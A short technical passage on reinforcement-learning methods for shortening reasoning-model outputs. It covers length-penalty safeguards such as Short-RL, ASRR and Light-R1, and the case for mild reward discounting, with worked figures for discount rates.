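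The 2025 survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* describes several further safeguards. Short-RL penalises length only in correct answers, or switches the penalty off when accuracy drops. ASRR applies no penalty until the model reaches a target accuracy. Light-R1 limits the reward for shortening correct answers to prevent "length collapse" early in training.

Fatemi and colleagues consider discounting safer than a penalty per token. When correct answers score 1 and incorrect ones score 0, discounting favours shorter correct answers but gives no advantage to quitting, because a blank response and a long failure both receive zero. But the discount has to be very mild. At γ = 0.999, a success 5,000 tokens away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, and at γ = 0.9999 it counts for about 61%.
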